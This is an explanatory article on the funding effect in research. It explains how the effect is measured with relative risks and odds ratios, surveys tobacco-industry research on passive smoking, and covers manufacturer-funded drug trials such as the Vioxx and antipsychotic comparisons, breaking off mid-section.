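# The funding effect: how sponsors shape the conclusions of industry-funded research and advocacy

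## What the funding effect is and how it is measured

The funding effect is the statistical tendency of research to favour the interests of whoever paid for it. In the mid-1980s social scientists compared drug studies funded by private companies with related studies funded by governments or nonprofit organisations, and found that the outcomes correlated with the source of funding. Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of environmental policy at Tufts University, recounts this history in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2013) and reports the same pattern in tobacco research and chemical toxicology. Other researchers have since looked for it in studies of food, drink and mobile phones.

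A sponsor is the company or trade body that pays for a study, employs its authors or supplies resources for it. A favourable conclusion is one that suits the sponsor's interests, which depend on what it sells. The maker of a new drug needs a study to show that the drug works. But the maker of a chemical already on the market needs only "we found no harm" or "the evidence of harm is insufficient", and a small or insensitive study can easily reach the latter.

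The National Academies, in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, define a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as the validity of research. The conflict exists whether or not anyone's judgement is actually influenced. It therefore describes a person's situation, unlike a funding effect, which is a pattern across many studies. Neither establishes that a particular scientist did anything wrong.

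Krimsky has also used the term in a stronger, causal sense. *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010) defines the funding effect as "an outcome in which commercial sponsorship of research influences its findings". Reutlinger (2020), a philosopher of science, uses a separate term, *sponsorship bias*, for the harmful case, in which a financially interested sponsor funded a study and its outcome is significantly and systematically wrong in a direction that suits the sponsor. The weaker, statistical sense of "funding effect" is more useful for measurement, because anybody can check it by counting study outcomes. Establishing sponsorship bias also requires some idea of what the right answer was.

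### Results and conclusions

Measuring the funding effect requires deciding whether to count studies' results, their conclusions, or both. Results are the numbers, such as how many patients recovered or how many animals developed tumours, and conclusions are what the authors say those numbers mean. Funding could influence either.

*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen et al., 2003) examined whether the conclusions of 370 trials varied with their funding, independently of their results. The experimental drug was recommended as the treatment of choice in 51% of trials funded by for-profit organisations and 16% of those funded by nonprofits. Better drugs did not fully explain this gap, because after adjustment for how well each drug had worked and for its adverse events, the drug still tended to be recommended more often when a company had funded the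 trial.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled the evidence on drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results about 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. Results and conclusions also agreed with each other less often in the sponsored studies. On these figures, some of the gap comes from generous interpretation, but most of it seems to be in the results already.

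### The standard method

To measure the funding effect, researchers usually collect the published studies on a single question, have readers who do not know who funded them classify their conclusions, and then compare the sponsored studies with the rest.

Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, measured the funding effect in research on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Their searches retrieved 538 articles, of which 206 met their written criteria. Two of the team then read each article's abstract and discussion with the title, journal, authors and sponsors removed. They classified a conclusion as favourable if it suggested a health benefit, or the absence of an expected harm, and contained nothing negative about the drink. They classified it as unfavourable if it suggested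 a harm, or the absence of an expected benefit, and contained nothing positive about the drink. All other conclusions were neutral, including any on which the two readers could not agree. A third member of the team classified each article's funding after seeing only a list of its sponsors and the drink it studied.

The blinding matters because "favourable" is a judgement, and a reader who expects industry studies to be favourable will read them that way. Blinding matters less when the outcome can be counted mechanically. Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, reviewed 59 laboratory experiments that exposed volunteers to mobile phone radiation. Their main measure was whether an article reported at least one statistically significant effect. They extracted the data from the abstracts twice, once with the funding visible and once without,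 and got identical results.

Blinding does not settle how to classify sponsors, and many cases are unclear. Lesser and colleagues put the US Department of Agriculture in an intermediate class because it works with producers to promote particular foods. They also recorded whether each sponsor stood to gain from a good finding or a bad one, since a sponsor may sell a rival product. A dairy body, for example, might welcome bad news about soft drinks. Huss and colleagues excluded an experiment that had money from a company selling shields against radiation, which stood to gain from evidence of harm.

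Of the 206 drink articles, 95 did not declare a funding source. The team excluded these and the articles with mixed funding, which left 76 for the main comparison. If industry funded some of the 95, the method could miss part of the effect.

### Relative risk and odds ratio

Suppose a team has done all this and finds that 80 of 100 sponsored studies are favourable, compared with 50 of 100 other studies (these numbers are invented). Two figures are commonly used to summarise such a result, and they look very different.

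The relative risk is one share divided by the other:

0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 1.6

Sponsored studies are 1.6 times as likely as the others to be favourable. The odds ratio instead compares the odds, which are the number of favourable studies for each unfavourable one. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4, among the sponsored studies and 50 to 50, or 1, among the others.

4 ÷ 1 = 4

Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to read the odds ratio as a relative risk and say that sponsored studies are "four times as likely" to be favourable. That is impossible here, since four times 50% is 200%. The two figures nearly coincide when the outcome is rare, but favourable conclusions are not rare. If 8 in 100 sponsored studies were favourable, against 5 in 100 others, the relative risk would still be 1.6 and the odds ratio would be about 1.65. Cochrane warns in its handbook for reviewers that the confusion is common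 in published work and exaggerates effects most when the outcome is frequent. Lesser and colleagues measured their effect in odds ratios but made this mistake in describing industry-funded articles as "approximately four to eight times more likely" to favour the sponsor.

The relative risk depends on which outcome is counted. In the invented example, unfavourable results make up 20% of sponsored studies and 50% of the others, so they are 2.5 times as common without sponsorship. That sounds like a larger effect than "1.6 times as likely to be favourable", but both figures come from the same table. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry money and in 85 of 106 trials that combined industry money with other sources. The odds ratio is 2.9. The relative risk of a favourable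 result is only 1.15, because most results in both groups were favourable, yet unfavourable results were about 2.5 times as common in the trials with mixed funding. A single ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the four counts used to calculate it.

Readers should also check how many studies were compared. In the mobile phone review, 4 of the 12 experiments funded only by industry reported a significant effect, against 9 of the 11 with public or charitable funding. The odds ratio was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.02 to 0.78. The whole range lies below 1, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure, but with so few studies its size is very uncertain.

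Small samples can also hide an effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of trials of probiotics and similar additives in infant formula, found no significant link between funder and conclusion. But 32 of its 40 industry trials had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of its 11 non-industry trials. That is a relative risk of about 1.26, almost exactly what the Cochrane review found for the efficacy of drugs and devices. With only 11 non-industry trials, a gap of that size could easily fail a significance test. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, which covers animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs, gave an estimate in the opposite direction, with a relative risk of a favourable result under industry sponsorship of 0.74 and an interval from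 0.44 to 1.23.

### Why an association is not yet proof of bias

Even if the numbers in the invented table (80 favourable studies in 100 against 50 in 100) were beyond dispute, they could have come about in several quite different ways.

Sponsors may back products that are likely to succeed. Hicks (2013), in *The Funding Effect*, reports Krimsky's point that a drug goes through long development before it reaches a clinical trial, and the company may have dropped the weak and dangerous compounds on the way. If so, sponsored trials get good results because the drugs are good. This is a serious explanation for new medicines but a poor one for milk or mobile phones, where sponsored and independent researchers study much the same thing and nobody has screened out the failures.

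The two groups of studies may also address different questions. A company with a new version of an old drug might test it on slightly different outcomes in slightly different patients, and the drug might really work better for those outcomes and patients. The phone experiments differed in both exposure and outcomes. The median exposure was 180 minutes in the industry experiments and 20 minutes in the public ones. Five of the 12 industry experiments and none of the 11 public ones measured hormone levels, while three public experiments and no industry ones tested cognition. Huss and colleagues adjusted for such differences one at a time and the association held, but they had too few studies to adjust for several at once.

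The choice of research question can also reflect the sponsor's interests. A drug trial needs a comparator, which is what the product is tested against. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the product with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Each such trial may be accurate, but a doctor can't learn from any of them whether the new drug works better than a rival company's older one.

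The independent studies may instead be the biased ones. Huss and colleagues raise this objection to their own finding, noting that public experiments may overstate the effects of radiation if public agencies and charities tend to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda. Publication bias could also distort independent research. Krimsky notes that positive findings are easier to publish, and in research on hazards a positive finding is a finding of harm. An academic who wants a publication and a company that wants reassurance therefore have opposite incentives, and the difference between their results does not show whose are further from the truth.

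Lesser and colleagues argue that scientists' pet theories, careers and politics tend to cancel out across a large group, since one person may advance by supporting a theory and another by debunking it, whereas industry money biases results in the same direction every time. They cite a study of trials in the *British Medical Journal* in which authors' financial interests were associated with favourable conclusions and their other competing interests were not. The argument works as long as independent researchers disagree with one another, which may not be true in a small field with one or two public funders. Among the phone experiments, those with mixed funding had the highest methodological quality, and 10 of those 14 reported an effect, a proportion much closer to that of the publicly funded experiments than to that of the industry-funded ones. This is some evidence against the idea that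 the publicly funded experiments were the outliers.

A researcher's opinion can also come before the funding. A study of calcium-channel blockers, a class of heart drugs, found that authors who defended the drugs' safety were far more likely to have financial ties to manufacturers. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) points out that the study could not establish which came first, the money or the opinion. Companies may have funded people who already agreed with them, a practice known as selective funding. Authors with ties to *competing* manufacturers were also less critical of the drugs than authors with no ties. This is hard to explain if scientists were protecting their funders' sales. It is easier to explain if companies choose researchers who favor drugs in general, or if researchers grow more sympathetic to the industry as a whole.

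Finally, publication bias is the distortion that arises when studies with welcome results are published more often than others. Suppose a sponsor pays for 160 studies, half come out favourable, and it withholds 60 of the 80 unfavourable ones. The journals then contain 80 favourable studies and 20 unfavourable ones. This misleads readers even if every published study is honest and the sponsored research as a whole was no more favourable than other research.

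Krimsky's 2013 article is about this gap between the table and its cause. Krimsky argues that the funding effect is "merely a symptom" of whatever factors produced the difference in outcomes, and that social scientists should keep their usual scepticism rather than take bias as the default hypothesis. On this view, a funding effect is a reason to look for bias. The caution is notable because Krimsky was a critic of commercial science who called for an outright ban on some conflicts of interest in the 2010 article. The association also doesn't establish whether any single study is biased. Krimsky told a medical newsletter, in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, that the effect holds "on a population scale".

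For drugs, however, *How pharmaceutical industry funding affects trial outcomes* argues that researchers have already demonstrated several causes of the funding effect, from trial design to publication bias, and traces them to close contact between companies and researchers. This is compatible with Krimsky's rule, which is right for a field where the only evidence is a table of four numbers. The rule applies less strongly where researchers have investigated the causes.

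### What stronger evidence looks like

One way to measure the funding effect is to compare trials that test the same drugs but have different sponsors. Oostrom (2024) does this for antidepressants and antipsychotics. Because the drugs are the same, a company's skill at choosing which drugs to back can't explain a difference in results between sponsors.

Internal company documents can show what a sponsor knew and intended, which counts of published conclusions cannot. The National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023) records a talk by David Michaels, a professor of public health at George Washington University, about PFOA, an industrial chemical that had contaminated drinking water. In 2002 West Virginia set a safe level of 150 parts per billion, on the recommendation of a consulting firm that DuPont had hired. DuPont's internal limit was 150 times lower. That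 gap is hard to explain as an honest difference over methods. But such documents mostly surface in lawsuits, so they come from companies that were sued, and they do not show how far the rest of an industry's research has shifted.

The direct way to test for publication bias is to look for unpublished results. If investigators recovered the 60 shelved studies in the invented example, the favourable share of the sponsored research would fall from 80% to 50%, and the funding effect would disappear from the full record but remain in the journals. If they searched everywhere and found no missing studies, the cause would have to be the choice of products, the study design or how the authors wrote up the results.

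## Tobacco industry research on passive smoking

Passive smoking means breathing other people's tobacco smoke, which is also called second-hand smoke or environmental tobacco smoke. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama, a Japanese epidemiologist, reported that non-smoking wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of non-smokers' wives. By 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease. These findings threatened cigarette sales because harm to bystanders is a reason to ban smoking in offices and aircraft, and people who can't smoke at work buy fewer cigarettes.

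The companies had anticipated the problem. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes a 1978 report in which a polling firm told the industry's trade association that the long-run "antidote" was credible medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless. Scientists could reasonably disagree about the evidence because the extra risk to any one non-smoker is fairly small. A large European study published in 1998 found 16% more lung cancer among non-smokers married to smokers, and an effect of that size is hard to distinguish from errors in the data.

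### What 106 review articles concluded

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Review articles summarise existing studies, so reviewers writing at about the same time have much the same evidence. This rules out one common explanation for a funding effect in drug research, that the sponsor tested better products.

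Barnes and Bero found the reviews in two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings. Two trained assessors with no disclosed conflicts of interest used a written protocol to score the quality of each review, without knowing who had written the review or what hypotheses the scores would test. The assessors and one of the two researchers then classified the conclusions. Barnes and Bero counted an author as industry-affiliated if they knew the author had received tobacco money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

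Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and industry-affiliated authors had written 29 of those 39. The full counts are:

| | Not harmful | Any other conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-affiliated authors | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Other authors | 10 | 65 | 75 |

The crude relative risk of a "not harmful" conclusion is:

(29 ÷ 31) ÷ (10 ÷ 75) = 0.935 ÷ 0.133 ≈ 7.0

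The crude odds ratio is far larger, because nearly all the affiliated reviews fell on one side:

(29 ÷ 2) ÷ (10 ÷ 65) = 14.5 ÷ 0.154 ≈ 94

After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, the odds ratio was 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) misread this as a relative risk, "88 times more likely", and Bero later made a similar mistake. The news item also attributes 31 of the 39 "not harmful" reviews to affiliated authors, but they wrote only 31 reviews in total.

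The confidence interval is so wide because only two affiliated reviews concluded that passive smoking is harmful. If one of them had concluded otherwise, the crude odds ratio would have been 195, while the relative risk would have risen only from 7.0 to 7.3. The relative risk is therefore the safer number to remember.

Barnes and Bero had expected the "not harmful" reviews to be of lower quality. But the adjustment barely changed the odds ratio, so the measured differences in quality do not explain the gap between affiliated and other authors. It is unclear whether quality had a separate influence, because its own odds ratio of 1.5 had an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5.

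The table can't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. Taking part in an industry-sponsored symposium was enough to make an author "affiliated", and organisers may well have invited people who already doubted the harm. The table also counts articles rather than authors, so a consultant who wrote five reviews would appear five times. It could also understate the link with industry, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding and some of the ten "independent" reviews that found no harm may have been written by people with unknown industry ties.

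The industry's explanation was that publication bias made reviews overstate the harm. Bero calls this argument invalid because about 20% of peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported non-significant findings, and such studies did get published, though about two years later than others. This goes too far, since a two-year delay itself biases any review written in the meantime, and some null results being published doesn't show that all of them were. Still, publication bias should make any careful reviewer more cautious, whoever is paying, so it is hard to see why it would persuade 94% of affiliated reviewers and only 13% of the rest.

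Tobacco companies could easily publish research in conference proceedings. Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles from 11 symposia on passive smoking, six of them industry-sponsored, with 100 randomly chosen journal articles. None of the symposia used peer review. Forty-six per cent of the symposium articles agreed with the industry that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 20% of the journal articles. The industry then cited the proceedings to regulators much as it would have cited journals.

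### The two research councils

Much of the industry's research money passed through organizations with neutral names. One of them, the Council for Tobacco Research, began in 1954 as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, convinced the chief executives of the largest US tobacco companies that it was better to support science than to shun it.

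The companies announced that the council would pay for independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. The council's Scientific Advisory Board was made up of respected researchers but did not review every grant. From 1966 industry lawyers made many of the funding decisions, and between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects". In a 1978 memo quoted by Bero, Ernest Pepples, general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote that the purposes of these projects included finding scientists and doctors who might serve as witnesses in lawsuits or before legislatures.

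Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) in 1988. Tobacco Tactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)* quotes a founding aim of moving beyond the "misplaced emphasis" on tobacco smoke alone. CIAR awarded two kinds of grants. Outside scientists reviewed the "peer-reviewed" projects, which received $11.2 million from 1989 to 1993. Tobacco executives on the board of directors chose the "special-reviewed" projects, which received $4.0 million.

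In *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996), Barnes and Bero compared the projects that executives had chosen with those selected by peer review. The executives' projects were more likely to concern tobacco smoke, to support the industry's position, and to be used in its arguments against smoking restrictions. Almost two-thirds of them dealt with second-hand smoke, while 70% of the peer-reviewed projects studied other indoor pollutants.

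This comparison is useful because the same companies funded both tracks but different people chose the projects. Part of the difference in results, however, comes from the topics, since a study of another pollutant can hardly support or contradict the industry on tobacco smoke. The peer-reviewed track may also have served the companies' purposes. Barnes and Bero suggest that it gave them credibility and drew attention to other sources of air pollution, which good scientists could do without distorting any results.

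Most of the executives' projects measured exposure to smoke rather than its health effects, which suited a frequent industry claim that non-smokers breathed in too little to matter. The results could depend heavily on which exposures were averaged together. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes a CIAR-funded project that pooled workplaces where smoking was restricted with workplaces where it was not. This made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. When the two kinds of workplace are separated, the same data show significant exposure where people could smoke. R.J. Reynolds was heavily involved in designing and carrying out the study, but the publications never clearly disclosed this.

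A study funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking, and industry witnesses used it to argue that smoking restrictions were unnecessary. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in the study.

Philip Morris also lobbied in Europe for standards of evidence under which officials would disregard any relative risk below 2.0, while backing an advocacy group called The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. Under those standards, officials would have disregarded the 16% increase in the European study, a relative risk of 1.16, however well it had been measured.

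### The Japanese spousal smoking study

Hirayama's study relied on women's own reports that they did not smoke, which was a real weakness. Smokers tend to marry smokers. If some of the "non-smoking" wives of smokers did smoke, their own cigarettes would raise the cancer rate in that group and make their husbands' smoke look more harmful than it was. Epidemiologists call this misclassification bias, and its size depended on how many Japanese women gave false answers.

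In *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, Hong and Bero used 48 internal documents to reconstruct how the companies tried to answer that study. The project seems to have begun as a grant proposal to CIAR from two Japanese researchers, Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa. In April 1991 Robert Pages of Philip Morris wrote that CIAR should not fund it, but that there might be a reason to say it had, to "hide" industry involvement. In the end Philip Morris paid directly, with support from R.J. Reynolds, British American Tobacco and three other companies.

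Industry officials then changed some of the proposal's objectives. The new version, dated August 1991, was labeled as confidential legal work, which shielded it from disclosure. Covington & Burling, a law firm with tobacco clients, received $30,000 to manage the project. Chris Proctor, chief scientist at British American Tobacco, was to be its "behind-the-scenes" director. Pages insisted that Proctor's name stay off any publication because "this should be a Japanese study", and predicted before there were any data that the results would probably contradict Hirayama's defenders. The questionnaire did not mention the tobacco industry.

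In the study, 400 married women answered questions and gave urine samples, which were tested for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. According to Hong and Bero, the main finding was that 22 of 106 women who said they had never smoked were misclassified. The paper concluded that studies like Hirayama's had "little scientific basis".

The original plan was to name Kagawa as principal author and not to list Peter Lee, a statistician and long-time industry consultant, as an author. Hong and Bero found seven drafts. The first listed only the Japanese investigators, the second added Lee, and from the third onwards Lee was the sole author. Chapman (2005), in *Research from tobacco industry affiliated authors*, explains that Proctor removed Yano because Yano would not agree with drafts Proctor had sent him to put his name to. The paper appeared in 1995 under Lee's name. It thanked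 Yano and acknowledged "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry".

That disclosure was true, and R.J. Reynolds later relied on it. A company spokesman told HealthDay that the paper had noted the industry's involvement "very clearly" and that Hirayama's study was seriously flawed. But the paper disclosed only that tobacco companies had paid for the work, not that a company scientist had directed it or that lawyers had managed it.

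Yano found out about the publication from Hong and Bero's article. He still had the original data, and in *Japanese spousal smoking study revisited* (Yano, 2005) he argued that Lee had left some of it out, that the urine measure was questionable, and that using all the data changed the conclusion. Lee stood by the paper. He replied that he had never meant to report every finding, that the data on non-smokers' exposure had no bearing on misclassification, and that women who give the same answer twice may be denying their smoking both times.

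The last of these replies is a fair point about method, and outsiders may reasonably disagree about how many Japanese women concealed their smoking. But the documents show that the companies wanted a particular answer and hid who was in charge. When the principal investigator disagreed with that answer, Proctor found another author. Yano did not side with anti-smoking campaigners either, and the same article accuses them of trying to intimidate researchers.

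A review of sudden infant death syndrome (cot death) gives more direct evidence that a sponsor changed a conclusion. The tobacco industry paid two researchers to write the review, and *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares two of their drafts with the published version. Philip Morris executives commented on the first draft, and the published conclusion about second-hand smoke was softer. The same researchers wrote every version, so the industry's choice of whom to fund can't explain the change.

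### The dispute over Enstrom and Kabat

In May 2003 the *British Medical Journal* published a paper by James Enstrom, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Geoffrey Kabat. Using a survey that the American Cancer Society had begun in 1959, they followed its Californian participants until 1998 and compared deaths among people who had never smoked according to whether their spouses smoked. They found no statistically significant relationship and concluded that the link between passive smoking and heart disease and lung cancer "may be considerably weaker than generally believed".

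The cancer society paid for the early work. A University of California programme funded by cigarette taxes supported the follow-up until 1997, then declined to continue, and CIAR paid for the rest. The paper disclosed all this at length. The industry's files also show that CIAR's board awarded the $525,000 through the track that executives controlled. In an earlier application, Enstrom had mentioned that his consulting work for tobacco lawyers raised serious questions about published findings on passive smoking.

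Critics attacked the paper before most people could read it. The American Cancer Society objected that the study had no properly unexposed comparison group, because smoke was so pervasive around 1959 that almost everyone had breathed it. If people married to non-smokers were inhaling smoke at work, their health would look like that of people married to smokers, even if smoke was harmful. Speaking for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Myers (2003) added in *New Study on Secondhand Smoke is Based on Flawed Science* that the result contradicted virtually every major public health body.

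Enstrom (2007), *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, answered each of these charges. He wrote that the industry had played no part in conducting, writing or publishing the study, and that nobody had identified an error in the results. The society says it repeatedly warned him against using the data this way. He calls that a fabrication and points out that its former head of epidemiology worked with him on the project until 2001. On exposure, he cites his 1999 survey. Among never-smokers whose spouses had also never smoked as of 1959, 61.7% of the women and 43.5% of the men reported no regular exposure to other people's smoke.

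Those figures refute the claim that everybody was exposed. But 38% of the women and 56% of the men in the comparison group reported regular exposure or did not clearly deny it, and the figures depend on what survivors remembered decades later. The cancer society therefore overstated a real problem, and the study probably understates any effect that exists.

The estimates differ less than the language of the dispute suggests. Enstrom pooled the US studies of spouses and got a relative risk of lung cancer of 1.10, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.21. The Surgeon General's 2006 report put the worldwide figure at 1.21, with an interval from 1.13 to 1.30. Enstrom complains that the report left out his paper by ending its lung cancer search in 2002 while citing later work elsewhere. His complaint is understandable, although a cut-off date is normal in a systematic review. Flor, Anderson and Ahmad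 (2024), in *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, rated the evidence for asthma, breast cancer and several other diseases as weak, but still concluded that second-hand smoke damages health.

Unlike in the Japanese study, nothing on record shows that anyone tampered with Enstrom and Kabat's results. The case looks more like selective funding. CIAR's directors had good reason to expect a result they would welcome from this researcher and dataset, and they funded the study even though an internal critic had raised several of the objections that the cancer society later made. The journal's editor, Richard Smith, defended publication throughout and wrote that it would be "antiscience" to systematically suppress research from one source.

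### How the files became public

Whistle-blowers circulated the first internal documents in the mid-1990s. In 1998 the state of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield settled a lawsuit against the major companies, and 46 states reached the Master Settlement Agreement with them. The settlements put millions of pages into public archives. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that the agreement also ordered the Council for Tobacco Research and CIAR to dissolve, and that a 2006 court verdict barred US tobacco companies from rebuilding them. Philip Morris had already started an External Research Program in 2000, with a structure much like CIAR's. Philip Morris International later funded another grant-maker, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World.

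The archives also contain research that the companies withheld. Philip Morris bought the German laboratory INBIFO in 1970, and Philip Morris executives decided which of its findings to release. They held back evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

A small group of researchers centred on Bero did much of the work on these files. Bero acknowledges grants from the American Cancer Society and from the same tax-funded programme that stopped supporting Enstrom. This funding is as relevant as that of industry scientists, but anyone can look up the memos and check the quotations.

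The archive of tobacco company documents is incomplete. The companies put lawyers in charge of research partly so that legal privilege would cover it. In 1986, Brown & Williamson's corporate counsel advised that the parent company's foreign laboratories should stop producing information helpful to plaintiffs. Some of the released British American Tobacco documents still have their contents blacked out.

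## Medicine trials paid for by the manufacturer

Unlike tobacco companies, which paid for research to defend a product already on sale, drug companies have to pay for research before they can sell a medicine, because regulators expect evidence from patients before approving it. Companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, according to figures cited in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). The best trials are randomised, meaning chance decides which patients get the drug and which get the comparator. Such trials leave much less room for opinion than a review article on passive smoking does, so a funding effect in drug trials is more surprising.

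### The pooled evidence

*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) reviewed the 30 studies found in a search for every study that had compared company-funded drug research with other drug research. Odds ratios could be calculated for 18 comparisons. When these were pooled, the odds of an outcome that favoured the sponsor were 4.05 times as high in company-funded research as in other research (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 5.51). Seven of the 18 comparisons concerned studies of whether a drug was worth its price, which depend more on assumptions than trials do. One of the few studies that found no difference covered HIV trials that the US National Institutes of Health had monitored.

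The team found only 13 of the 30 studies through database searches. The other 17 came from reference lists, outside experts and the team's own files. People who collect papers on industry bias may well have more of the papers that found bias than of those that didn't, so the true figure could be somewhat lower.

The Cochrane review of 2017 updated this work with a search that ran to 2015 and covered 75 papers. It used relative risks. The main comparisons between sponsored and other studies in the Cochrane review were:

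| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

These numbers may describe much the same gap as the odds ratio of 4.05, although they look far smaller. If two-thirds of independent studies are favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that 89% of sponsored studies are, which gives a relative risk of about 1.3. The two reviews do not independently confirm each other, though, since Lexchin and Bero worked on both.

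The evidence on harms is very thin. It comes from four papers, and the confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored trials could be either much more likely or less likely than other trials to make a drug look safe. The Cochrane team rated this evidence very low quality, compared with moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions.

Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap. Reviewers normally check whether a trial assigned patients truly at random, whether the staff who enrolled patients could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and assessors knew who was getting which drug (blinding), whether many patients dropped out, and whether the authors left out some outcomes. Sponsored trials did better than others on blinding and as well on the rest. Lexchin and colleagues had earlier found that none of the 13 studies that examined methods rated industry research as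 worse, and that four of the nine with statistical tests rated it as better.

The Cochrane team concluded that sponsored studies have a bias that the standard checks miss. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the results would look the same if companies simply tested better drugs. Lexchin and colleagues doubted that explanation, arguing that researchers can't predict how trials will turn out. Oostrom's later data suggest that the explanation is partly right, because companies tend to test more effective drugs than academics and governments do.

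### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

The standard checks assess whether a trial was a sound way to answer its question. But the sponsor usually has a large say in choosing that question, and the answers to some questions are fairly predictable.

The simplest way to get a good result is to test the drug against a weak alternative. Lexchin and colleagues describe a study of trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in which 60% of the industry-funded trials tested a new treatment against a placebo or no treatment, versus 21% of the publicly funded ones. In another case, the company that sold fluconazole, an antifungal drug, paid for research that compared it with oral amphotericin B. The body absorbs amphotericin B poorly in that form, so the comparison favored fluconazole.

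Trials can also compare the sponsor's drug with a good drug at the wrong dose. In a set of manufacturer-funded trials of anti-inflammatory painkillers, some used doses of the two drugs that were not equivalent. In most of those, the sponsor's drug had the higher dose, which could make it look more effective.

The choice of comparator also affects what a trial reveals about harm. *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (Sterne, 2013) uses the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold as gentler on the stomach than older drugs. A Merck-funded trial published in 2000 compared it with naproxen, one of those older drugs. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach complications but five times the risk of a heart attack. The researchers suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a later trial confirmed the danger. By then, an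 estimated 80 million people had taken it.

A pooled analysis in 2006 found that drugs like Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, as did high doses of two other common painkillers, ibuprofen and diclofenac. High-dose naproxen did not. If Merck had compared Vioxx with diclofenac instead of naproxen, the trial might have shown little difference in heart attacks and attracted no attention. The alarming heart attack figure was in the published paper for four years, but the interpretation of it was questionable.

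The choice of patients also matters. Oostrom recounts a dispute over the herbal remedy St John's wort. A 1996 analysis without company funding found that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. Critics objected that the patients in Pfizer's trial were seriously depressed, and that even the remedy's supporters did not think it worked for such patients. Both findings could be correct, since the remedy may work for milder depression but not for severe depression.

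### Antipsychotics that beat each other

All these choices come up in trials of antipsychotics, the main drugs for schizophrenia. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres and colleagues collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. Companies had helped fund 33 of the trials. The team took 30 abstracts from these, replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured.

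Of the 30 abstracts, 27 favoured the sponsor's drug, and the two doctors agreed every time on which drug an abstract favoured. The share was about the same among abstracts from peer-reviewed publications, where 19 of 21 favoured the sponsor's drug.

Trials of the same drugs can reach contradictory results when rival manufacturers pay for them. Eli Lilly funded five trials comparing its drug Zyprexa (olanzapine) with Janssen's Risperdal (risperidone), and Zyprexa won all five. Janssen funded four trials comparing the two, and Risperdal won three, as California Healthline reports in *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*. According to Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch*, Janssen criticised one of Lilly's trials the day after it was presented at a 1996 conference, then announced its own trial. Two years later, Janssen presented early results that favoured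 Risperdal.

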